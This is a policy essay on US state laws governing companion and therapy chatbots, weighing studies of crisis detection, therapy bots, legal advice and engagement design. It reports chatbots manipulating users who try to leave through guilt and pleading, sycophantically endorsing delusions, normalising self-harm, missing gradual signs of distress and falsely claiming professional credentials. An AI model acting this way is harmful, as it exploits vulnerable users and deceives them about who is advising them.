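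People often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1 percent of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9 percent of implicit ones.

Their own experiment tested responses to distress that emerges gradually. They scripted 21 messages from a user who wanted help with everyday things like cooking or replying to a friend, and inserted five remarks, such as a mention of sleeping badly, that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The remarks came either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Three mental health support workers in London helped write the remarks, and two of them set the minimum response they would expect, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations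 in June and July 2026, including controls without any of the remarks. The table gives the share of final replies that met the workers' minimum.

| Model | All five remarks in one message | Remarks spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

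Spreading out the remarks barely changed the support workers' expectations, but it drastically changed the behaviour of four of the six models. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57 percent of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1 percent of the others. The researchers tested the models without the extra filters and instructions that companies add to their apps, so the finished products may do better. But real conversations can run to thousands of messages, and the one tested had 21.

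Neither state's duty would apply to these conversations, because the user never mentions suicide or self-harm. Peart and colleagues criticise both laws for this. They also suggest that such laws, together with the lawsuits, may help explain the results. A company can write a rule for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test it and defend it in court, which is much harder for five passing remarks. Peart and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the laws may be directing safety work towards the cases that chatbots already handle best.

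Chatbots can also miss explicit suicidal statements in a long conversation. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers inserted suicidal statements into therapy transcripts, and models flagged them less reliably the later they appeared. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A filter that reads one message at a time would detect little risk in Setzer's words about coming home in his last exchange, but he had talked openly about suicide to the same bot before. Neither law explicitly requires software to consider the whole conversation, though a court or the attorney general could in time read that requirement into New York's "reasonable efforts" and California's "evidence-based methods".

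No system will catch everyone, and trained people miss many cases too. Among 1,538 people in the UK who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88 percent to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Chatbot operators also have to detect risk at scale. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of these people and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would correctly flag 1,425 and wrongly flag 9,985, so about seven of every eight flags would be wrong. Showing a phone number to people flagged by mistake does little harm, but the same error rate would be a serious problem for a rule that required operators to call the police or a parent.

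### When the chatbot makes it worse

California's law also assumes that a chatbot can add to the danger, and a study of the companion app Replika provides direct evidence for this. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. Replika acted as each user's boyfriend or girlfriend. Another language model judged 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies to be harmful. The app often mirrored or normalised what the user said about self-harm, restricting food or violent fantasies. Its replies were mostly curious or caring and hardly ever disapproving.

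This fits the complaint about Setzer's bot better than a simple failure to notice does. Replika's warm responses to the disclosures were part of the problem. The worst rates came in scenarios about compensating for eating (62.5 percent) and about substance use (56.2 percent), where it is doubtful that either state's crisis duty applies.

### Does a referral help?

If the detection works, the user sees a crisis line's number. There is reasonable evidence that calling one helps. In a 2007 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres and found that they were significantly less suicidal by the end of the call. Among the 380 they could reach again within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have improved without the call.

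But a chatbot's notice helps only if the person makes the call. The closest test is a 2019 trial by Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock on Koko, a peer support app. Software identified posts by users in crisis and offered them referrals. Only 21.8 percent said they were very likely to use the referrals. Common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. A random half of the users then received a short automated exchange about what was holding them back, which increased the reported use of crisis services by 23 percent. Fewer than half answered the follow-up, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that a phone number alone is a weak referral and that a short conversation can improve it.

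That creates a difficulty for California's law. The safest way for an operator to prevent "suicide content" may be to have the chatbot drop the subject and show a crisis line number. Someone who just wants to talk could then no longer discuss it with the chatbot they had chosen. In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20 percent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said that it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11 percent said that they had received harmful information about suicide. These self-reports can't establish what the chatbots caused, but a rule that stops chatbots from discussing suicide would probably affect both groups.

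### Is a protocol enough?

Garcia testified for SB 243 and defended it after the amendments. In a statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office, she said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to discuss suicide with "a child or vulnerable individual". The law guarantees less, since it requires a protocol and not a result. A more modest argument for it is that operators must now plan for users who mention suicide. Before these laws, an operator could offer a companion to millions of lonely people without any such plan. Writing one takes little effort, and publishing it lets outsiders compare it with what the chatbot does. The California State Association of Psychiatrists also valued the annual data, although its letter praised a count of suicidal thoughts detected among minors, which the final law doesn't require.

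TechNet, a trade group, thought the law went too far in allowing private lawsuits. It warned that these would punish companies for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delays a three-hour reminder, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, as in New York.

State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies on a broader theory than either law contains. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, the first such case by a state according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then abused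 that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

No court had ruled on these allegations when the states filed. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average. An average provides little information about the few teenagers who use it for hours.

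The states sued under general consumer protection law. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have their own companion chatbot laws, but these don't take effect until 2027. Consumer protection law also suits the states' theory better, because it lets a state argue that the product's agreeable manner was itself deceptive, whether or not a user ever mentioned suicide.

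## Utah, Nevada and Illinois: laws on therapy by chatbot

People bring chatbots many troubles unrelated to suicide, such as panic attacks, a divorce or a bad month at work. Crisis protocols don't apply to these conversations, in which the chatbot answers much as a counsellor might. Utah, Nevada and Illinois each passed a law on chatbots in this role in 2025. Utah lets companies offer them under certain conditions, while Nevada and Illinois forbid it.

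### What the three laws allow

Governor Cox signed Utah's HB 452 in late March, together with the two bills that narrowed the state's disclosure rules, according to Gluck. To count as a "mental health chatbot" under the law, a chatbot must hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the company must present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would have to believe that it can. Chatbots that only recite scripted exercises, or only match people with human therapists, are exempt.

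The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after any seven-day gap in use, and whenever the user asks. It may not sell or share users' messages. It may advertise in the conversation if it labels the advertisement and names the sponsor, but it may not use what the user has said to choose the product. For example, it can't advertise sleeping pills to a user because they mentioned insomnia. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

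Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, signed AB 406 on 5 June, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care "if provided by a natural person". The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Licensed clinicians may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to treat patients.

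Illinois's HB 1806 became law on 1 August (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). The resulting act, *Public Act 104-0054*, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Therapists may not let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". New York, by contrast, requires operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts.

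By September 2026, Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had also passed mental health chatbot laws, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado's governor signed a psychotherapy bill on 3 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) lets an AI talk therapeutically with a therapist's client only while the therapist takes part in real time. It doesn't stop a company from offering a chatbot directly to the public, as long as the company doesn't claim that the chatbot provides psychotherapy or that conversations with it are as confidential as those with a therapist.

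### Bad advice from an unqualified practitioner

In *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, Hernandez compared therapy chatbots to a provider "only pretending to have medical training" who diagnoses a patient with stomach pain. The Illinois law's purpose clause makes the same comparison, listing among its aims the protection of consumers from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Nevada's legislators put their AI rules in the same section as a rule against unlicensed humans who call themselves therapists.

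In this account, the victim is a patient who can't judge the quality of care. The chatbot gives bad advice because it lacks a clinician's competence, and the company is at fault for offering it to the public at all. The remedy is to restrict therapy to people who have proved their competence. This helps only if a licence is a reasonable guide to competence, and if patients who lose the chatbot either find a licensed human or are better off with no therapy than with the chatbot.

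Illinois exempts religious counselling and peer support, so a volunteer who has recovered from addiction can comfort a stranger without any clinical training. This doesn't quite fit the idea that incompetence is the whole problem with chatbots, because an untrained volunteer would then be dangerous too. Legislators may have thought that a human volunteer has common sense and a conscience that a chatbot lacks, or they may not have wanted to regulate churches. The purpose clause mentions respect for "community-based and faith-based mental health support", which suggests that the second reason played at least some part.

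Professional interest also shaped these laws. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV) says it led the campaign for AB 406, and describes unregulated AI as a risk to both public safety and "the integrity of licensed professionals". Lawyers have a similar rule against the unauthorised practice of law. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that lawyers start more enforcement complaints under that rule than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a year. A profession may be right about a danger, but because it can gain from a ban, its testimony is weaker evidence of harm than a patient's would be.

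### A product that a company can test

Utah's law includes a different kind of protection, which can apply while the chatbot stays on the market. A company has a defence against accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing code, including practising without a licence, if it filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the system responds to an acute risk of physical harm. The company must also keep records of the underlying models and the training data.

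The policy's most demanding requirement is testing. Before release and regularly afterwards, the company must test that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. The Utah Legislature therefore treated a therapy chatbot somewhat like a car or a medical device. In this model, the danger comes from a defect, the company is at fault if it didn't look for the defect or fix it, and testing protects users if it can find the defect before they do.

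This standard is hard to apply because a company would need to know how often therapy with a human makes people worse, and then run a study large enough to compare the two. In practice it will probably write test conversations and have clinicians grade the replies. The law doesn't require the state to approve the policy, so nobody outside the company has to check the tests until something has gone wrong. The company then has to prove that it was following its policy, which gives it a reason to keep honest records. The defence is also too narrow to protect a company from an injured user's lawsuit over a defective product, and the law states that it does not recognise a chatbot as a licensed therapist.

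### Why a licence fits a chatbot only in part

People have long disputed whether software can practise a profession. Escher and colleagues describe a 1999 ruling that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills, had practised law in Texas. The Texas legislature then exempted software that carries a disclaimer. In a current case, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool".

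Nevada's drafters avoided this problem by asking what the service would be if a human provided it, and by placing the duty on the company. But a licence consists of several protections, and some suit a chatbot better than others. An examination, for example, is less informative about a chatbot than about a human. Researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, although others have disputed how they measured it. A human who passes has usually also learned to ask a client what happened, but an examiner cannot safely infer that a chatbot has.

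Therapists behave more carefully because they know a board can suspend them. That threat can't deter a chatbot, so the law has to threaten its maker instead. A therapist with a bad habit also harms only his own clients, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with every user in the state, and an update can change its behaviour overnight without a new exam. However, the best argument for Utah's approach is that a company can run the same difficult conversation a thousand times before release, which no licensing board can do with a human candidate.

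Confidentiality is easier to transfer because legislators can impose it on the company. Utah's did so in part by limiting the sale of data and the targeting of advertisements. Those limits also address a danger unrelated to competence. A therapist owes loyalty to the client, but a chatbot's owner may earn more by keeping the user talking or by selling things. The safety policy described in Utah's law must explain how the company "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit".

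### Colorado's rule for lawyers, dietitians and doctors

Colorado's companion chatbot law, HB 26-1263, addresses false credentials in other professions as well as therapy. From January 2027, operators may not present an AI service as a licensed health care, legal, mental health or dietary professional, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists sixteen enacted laws and marks only Colorado's as covering professional services outside health.

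The Colorado Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2026), a professional association, supported the bill. Lauren Pickens, testifying for the academy, told senators that more than one well-known chatbot had called itself "my dietitian colleague" while she was using it for work. When she objected, the chatbot apologised but later did it again. She worried that people with diabetes, kidney disease or an eating disorder might rely on such a chatbot instead of clinical care.

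It isn't clear that the law covers her example. The bill as introduced would have forbidden an operator to imply that its output was equivalent to a professional's. The version as amended by the House in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), covers only output that "states" this equivalence, and only if the operator acts "knowingly or recklessly". The official summary of the final act also refers to stating. If a chatbot picked up the phrase from its training text without anyone at the company intending it, a court would have to decide whether the company was reckless in not preventing it. Pickens's experience suggests that preventing it takes more than correcting the chatbot in conversation.

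The rule also doesn't restrict the advice itself. A chatbot can draft a divorce petition or plan a kidney patient's meals, provided it doesn't claim a professional's credentials. Colorado's legislators therefore treated the problem much as Maine's did, as users being mistaken about who is answering them, though in Colorado the mistake is about credentials.

### What the trials and audits found

The best evidence that a therapy chatbot can help comes from a randomised trial that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published in 2025. They tested Therabot, a chatbot they built for treatment and trained on therapeutic conversations written by experts. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. A randomly chosen half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among the users, symptoms fell by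 an average of 51 percent for depression, 31 percent for anxiety and 19 percent for concerns about eating and weight. For all three conditions, users improved more than people on the waiting list.

The effects are large, but a waiting list is easy to outperform, since people who know that help is coming later may put off helping themselves. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot, so even this evidence wouldn't satisfy Utah's standard, which requires a comparison with therapy. Staff also monitored the conversations and sometimes stepped in, which wouldn't happen with a cheap app.

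In a 2025 study led from Stanford, Jared Moore, Nick Haber and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with such a person. The models expressed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. The researchers then sent language models and commercial therapy bots messages from a user with delusions, suicidal thoughts or similar symptoms. Human therapists replied appropriately 93 percent of the time, and the commercial bots less than 60 percent. In one test the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, and a therapy bot gave the height of one.

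Moore and colleagues tested single replies to messages chosen for their difficulty, while the Therabot trial measured how ordinary patients felt after a month, so the results don't contradict each other. Peart and colleagues tested more recent models with scattered hints of distress and found that the models' responses differed widely.

The broadest audit of professional advice by chatbots concerns law. Escher and colleagues collected 65 cases in which courts had ruled on the unauthorised practice of law, in fields such as immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. They turned each case into a first-person story with three requests for the kind of help that courts reserve for lawyers. They put each request to 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's location and three times without. A language model, which agreed moderately well with human labels, classified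 58.4 percent of the 26,910 replies as legal advice reserved for lawyers. The share ranged from 20.3 percent for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1.

Newer models gave significantly more legal advice. They seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, although that trend could be due to chance. In nearly every model, referrals became rarer after the first reply. Four attorneys read ten conversations each and criticised the advice in every field as incomplete or misleading, and at times dangerous. One noted that chatbots hadn't asked car accident victims about neurological injuries, which clients tend not to mention because they focus on broken bones. An immigration attorney objected that a chatbot had asked about a user's arrest history and visa violations, although no legal privilege protected the answers.

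The requests were written to elicit legal advice, so the 58.4 percent doesn't estimate how often chatbots give it in ordinary use. No one compared the advice with what these people would otherwise have had, which for many is no lawyer at all. The attorneys' objections are more useful than the percentage because they show what went wrong in particular conversations.

### Access to care

The main argument for allowing therapy chatbots is that many people can't get mental health care. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is a weak scientific control but resembles the situation of many people with depression. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that AB 406 could "prematurely deny" Nevadans a safe and effective treatment. Nevada's legislators evidently expected people to use chatbots anyway, because they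 also told the state to publish recommended practices for people who turn to AI for relief from a mental health condition.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the products on sale are not Therabot, and that a person in distress will have trouble telling a good product from a bad one. Bad care can also delay effective treatment. Kara Belfer, a psychologist at Children's Hospital Colorado who submitted testimony alongside the Colorado Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, cited a national survey in which 13.1 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice. Among young people with mental health concerns who had used it for support, 41 percent hadn't been encouraged to seek professional or crisis help, and about one in three sought no further help after using the chatbot. Belfer argued that heavy use reflects barriers to care and doesn't show that chatbots are meeting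 the need.

She also testified that 69 percent of those who sought support from AI used only general-purpose tools. Nevada's ban on offering AI systems applies to those "specifically programmed" for care, which probably excludes ChatGPT. Illinois's law could reach further because its definition of therapy includes any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health, but it exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy. The bans therefore mainly restrict products that companies build for treatment, including any that clinicians have tested, while people in both states can still confide in a general assistant that nobody built or tested for that purpose.

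Utah's law has a milder version of the same weakness. A company can avoid most of it by making no claims about mental health, unless a reasonable person would still expect the chatbot to help with a condition. The law does at least allow for a product like Therabot. Because the chatbots differ so much, testing each one seems better than banning the category, but only if someone outside the company eventually reviews the tests.

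### Does more knowledge make the advice safer?

Neither Nevada nor Illinois created any way for a chatbot to qualify, however good it becomes. Their legislators either thought competence would never be enough or didn't consider that it might be. If chatbots give bad advice because they don't know enough, better models should be safer, and legislators could relax the rules as models improve. Some errors do fit this explanation. In the legal audit, an early DeepSeek model told users to submit documents that don't exist, and a more capable model is less likely to invent a form.

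Other errors in the audit seem to come from failing to question the user's request, rather than from ignorance. When users facing foreclosure asked how to stop the sale of their homes, several chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, knew the relevant law and suggested legal steps such as filing for bankruptcy, which would halt the sale. An attorney objected that the chatbots should first have found out whether the owner could afford to keep the house, or would do better to sell it privately.

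How much advice a chatbot gives also depends on what its developer wants. In its 2023 guidelines, Anthropic told its models to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares the model to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave prohibited legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole gap. Even if a more capable model makes fewer mistakes per answer, total harm could rise if it answers far more of the questions that earlier models referred to professionals.

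The gap between knowing and helping may be wider in therapy. Moore and colleagues found that language models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy, and that larger and newer models did no better. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that harmful behaviour can come from training towards the wrong objective, from commercial incentives, or from serving what a user wants now over what the user wants on reflection. They compare the last of these to giving a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. They propose these causes for others to test, and their paper is about AI companions, but the comparison applies easily to therapy. Therapists often have to tell clients things they don't want to hear, and a chatbot tuned on users' approval may have learned to avoid doing so.

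A licensing exam would mostly miss this fault, because a chatbot may give the right answer on the exam and still not give it to a user. Utah's testing requirement could catch it, because it covers risk to the user whatever the cause. But companies would have to test long conversations in which the user pushes for the wrong answer, and Utah's law lets them choose which conversations to test.

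## Washington's HB 2225: emotional dependence as a product of design

Washington's legislators tried to keep children from becoming so attached to a chatbot that they find it hard to stop using it, a harm that crisis protocols and therapy rules barely address. California's legislature removed most of the rules on this harm from SB 243 before passing the bill. Washington's HB 2225 goes much further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes it as the most prescriptive of the California, Oregon and Washington laws, partly because it limits engagement design.

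Governor Bob Ferguson requested the bill. In March 2026 the Senate passed it 43 to 5 and the House 74 to 21, and Ferguson signed it on 24 March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The eight techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", meaning techniques that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. The duty applies when the operator knows that the user is under 18 or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The law gives eight examples of these techniques. Three come from *House Bill 2225* (2025), the version that sponsors filed on New Year's Eve, and legislators added the other five in under three months.

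| Technique | In the original bill? | Must the output be "designed" for this? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Yes | No |
| Excessive praise that fosters attachment or prolongs use | Yes | Yes |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave or cut down | Yes | No |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | No | No |
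| Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | No | Yes |
| Encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults | No | No |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | No | Yes |
| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going | No | No |

The ban on romance has no exception for fiction, so it could cover a love story that a 17-year-old writes with a chatbot playing one of the characters. The rule on spending is narrower and still lets an operator charge a monthly fee for a companion, as long as the chatbot doesn't tell the child that the relationship depends on payment.

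Because the list begins with "including", a court could apply the ban to unlisted techniques. Jon Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, argued that the original bill had left out the most powerful technique, having chatbots refer to themselves in the first person. Legislators didn't add it. Banning it would have affected almost every chatbot on the market, including those that nobody treats as a friend.

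Gluck and Fryc's tracker marks Washington's law as covering sycophancy, but the word doesn't appear in the text. The nearest example is the one about excessive praise, which deals with flattery and not with agreement. Suppose a teenager wrongly believes that all their friends despise them, and the chatbot agrees. It hasn't praised anyone. The attorney general could argue that constant agreement is an unlisted way of prolonging an emotional relationship, but agreeable bad advice that has no effect on the relationship would still fall outside the ban. (California's legislators have written a definition of sycophancy itself.)

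The law also requires a notice at the start of an interaction, and every hour after that, to remind minors that the chatbot is artificial. The original bill set the interval for minors at three hours, which is still the interval for adults. Unlike California's notice, Washington's doesn't have to suggest a break, so it addresses only the mistaken belief that the chatbot is human.

### Where the law puts the cause

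In the law's findings, the legislature attributes the danger to the technology, describing companion chatbots as "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy", and never mentions profit. The statement of intent that follows covers disclosure, crisis response and sexual content, but not manipulation.

The commercial theory appears only in the bill's list of techniques, where every example would tend to increase use or spending. The implicit risk model is roughly that a company earns more from a child who keeps coming back, so it builds a companion that acts hurt when the child leaves, and the child comes to rely on it and spends less time with other people. In this model, the company is at fault because it chose this design, and it can end the harm by removing the techniques. But removing them would end the harm only if the attachment comes mainly from the techniques, and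 some children may become attached simply because a chatbot answers them patiently, even in the middle of the night.

Pincus stated the theory more bluntly in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, on the Senate's version of the bill, saying that chatbot makers have "every incentive to intentionally manipulate users". This is plausible, but the incentive depends on how a company makes its money. Each reply uses computing power, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee loses a little money on every extra message, but it gains if users feel unable to cancel. A company that sells advertising gains from longer conversations, and Pincus told legislators that operators are increasingly moving towards advertising.

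It is less clear that the law requires anyone to have intended the harm. For three of the eight examples, the output must be "designed" to have its effect, so an operator accused of excessive praise could reply, as under Georgia's similar rule, that nobody designed it. The other five don't depend on a purpose. A chatbot that pleads with a child not to leave is using a listed technique even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

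An amendment further weakens the purely commercial reading. The original bill required operators to "prohibit" the techniques, while the final law requires them to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" them. The softer wording would be odd if companies only ever used the techniques on purpose, because they could simply stop. It makes more sense if operators don't fully control what their chatbots generate. The change may have had more to do with limiting liability than with anyone's view of machine learning, but the final law fits techniques a chatbot produces unintentionally about as well as those a company chooses.

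Pincus's example shows how hard it is to separate deliberate manipulation from an accident of training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, admitting that it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI later attributed the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suggests an accident more than a plan to manipulate people. But companies have a commercial reason to train on what users like, and doing so may make a model manipulative even if the company didn't intend it.

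Legislators also narrowed who is responsible. The original bill defined an operator to include anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot, while the final version covers only those who make one available or control access to it. If a small firm rents a clingy model and sells it as a companion, the firm has to address the clinginess, even if it had no part in the training that produced it.

### Suing over a relationship

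Washington enforces the law through its Consumer Protection Act. Any violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act and as an unfair method of competition, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), individuals can seek actual damages, which a court may triple, as well as legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. They can't claim a fixed sum per violation, such as the $1,000 California allows. KNKX (2026) reported that the technology industry still objected to private lawsuits because of the added liability for developers.

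The Consumer Protection Act best suits the commercial part of the harm, because it allows private suits over injury to a person's "business or property". Parents could try to recover what their child spent on gifts for a chatbot. It would be much harder to recover anything for a year in which the child stopped seeing friends, although that harm is closer to what the legislature described in its findings. Families might still bring a product liability claim for it, as Megan Garcia did.

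### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence for the commercial theory comes from how companion apps respond when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In about two of every five, the app responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though they weren't free to go. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, did none of this.

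The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, randomly varying how a chatbot responded to a goodbye. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

Because people were randomly assigned the replies they received, the experiments show that the replies cause people to stay longer. But they measured only the minutes after a goodbye, and dependence takes longer to develop. They also don't show whether the apps' makers intended the effect. If manipulation drives customers away in the long run, a company might be better off without it, and its presence could be a sign of carelessness. Intent hardly matters for Washington's remedy, since Flourish's clean record suggests that companies can build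 a chatbot that lets people leave.

### Dependence and relief

The most direct evidence on whether design causes attachment comes from a set of randomised trials with 3,532 participants, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported in December 2025. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed to participants more, and produced more attachment, than weaker or stronger versions. After a month, participants showed signs of still wanting the chatbot, but using it had not discernibly improved their psychological or social health.

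This supports the legislature's assumption that a developer can change how attached people become by changing how the chatbot behaves. It also complicates the list of techniques, because if moderate warmth creates more attachment than extreme warmth, a company could remove every pleading farewell and still have a product that people find hard to stop using.

In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a project of OpenAI and MIT, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less with other people. The trial is often cited as proof that chatbots make people lonely, but it didn't randomise how much people talked to the chatbot, so this finding is only a correlation. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, far less than the teenagers in the lawsuits.

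Average results may not reflect the people legislators were worried about. In a companion study, OpenAI researchers analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. A law aimed at dependence could be worthwhile even if most users are fine, but its benefits will be hard to detect in studies of a thousand ordinary adults.

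Other experiments, several also led by De Freitas, have found that companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, a companion consistently reduced users' loneliness over a week. The benefit seemed to depend especially on whether people felt heard.

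These results don't contradict the case for HB 2225, because a product can relieve loneliness in the short term and make it worse over a year. Relief after each conversation would be a good reason for a lonely person to keep coming back. The worse moods that *Beyond Her* found among vulnerable users would fit this pattern, though some of those users may have been getting worse anyway. Nobody has yet run a randomised trial long enough to show which effect is larger.

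The experiments by De Freitas, Kirk and Fang all involved adults, whereas Washington's list protects only minors. There is no comparable trial with children, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve an attempt to make 14-year-olds dependent on a chatbot. Legislators had to assume that teenagers respond at least as strongly as adults do, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

### How Colorado would judge "reasonable measures"

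HB 2225 doesn't define "reasonable measures". Colorado's HB 26-1263 uses the same phrase, and the state's attorney general has drafted rules to explain it. The Colorado law requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from giving minors responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". The law doesn't require rules on chatbots, but the attorney general's office thought they would clarify companies' obligations, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

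Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, investigators would consider whether the operator regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether the safeguards still worked after the model or product changed. They would also consider whether the operator monitored the service and promptly fixed any weaknesses. The scenarios should test for six kinds of behaviour, including telling a child to keep conversations secret, implying that only the chatbot understands them, and using expressions of loneliness or guilt to keep them talking.

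Suppose a companion app starts telling 15-year-olds, after an update, that it will be miserable without them. Under the draft, an investigator would want to know whether the operator had ever tested how the chatbot responds when a teenager says goodbye, whether it repeated the test after the update, and what it did when parents complained. The investigator wouldn't need evidence that the operator had instructed the chatbot to say this.

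Colorado's draft also moves away from intent in other places. The state, like Nebraska, bans unpredictable rewards for minors only when the operator intends them to increase engagement. The department could infer that intent partly from whether the rewards lengthen sessions or bring minors back more often.

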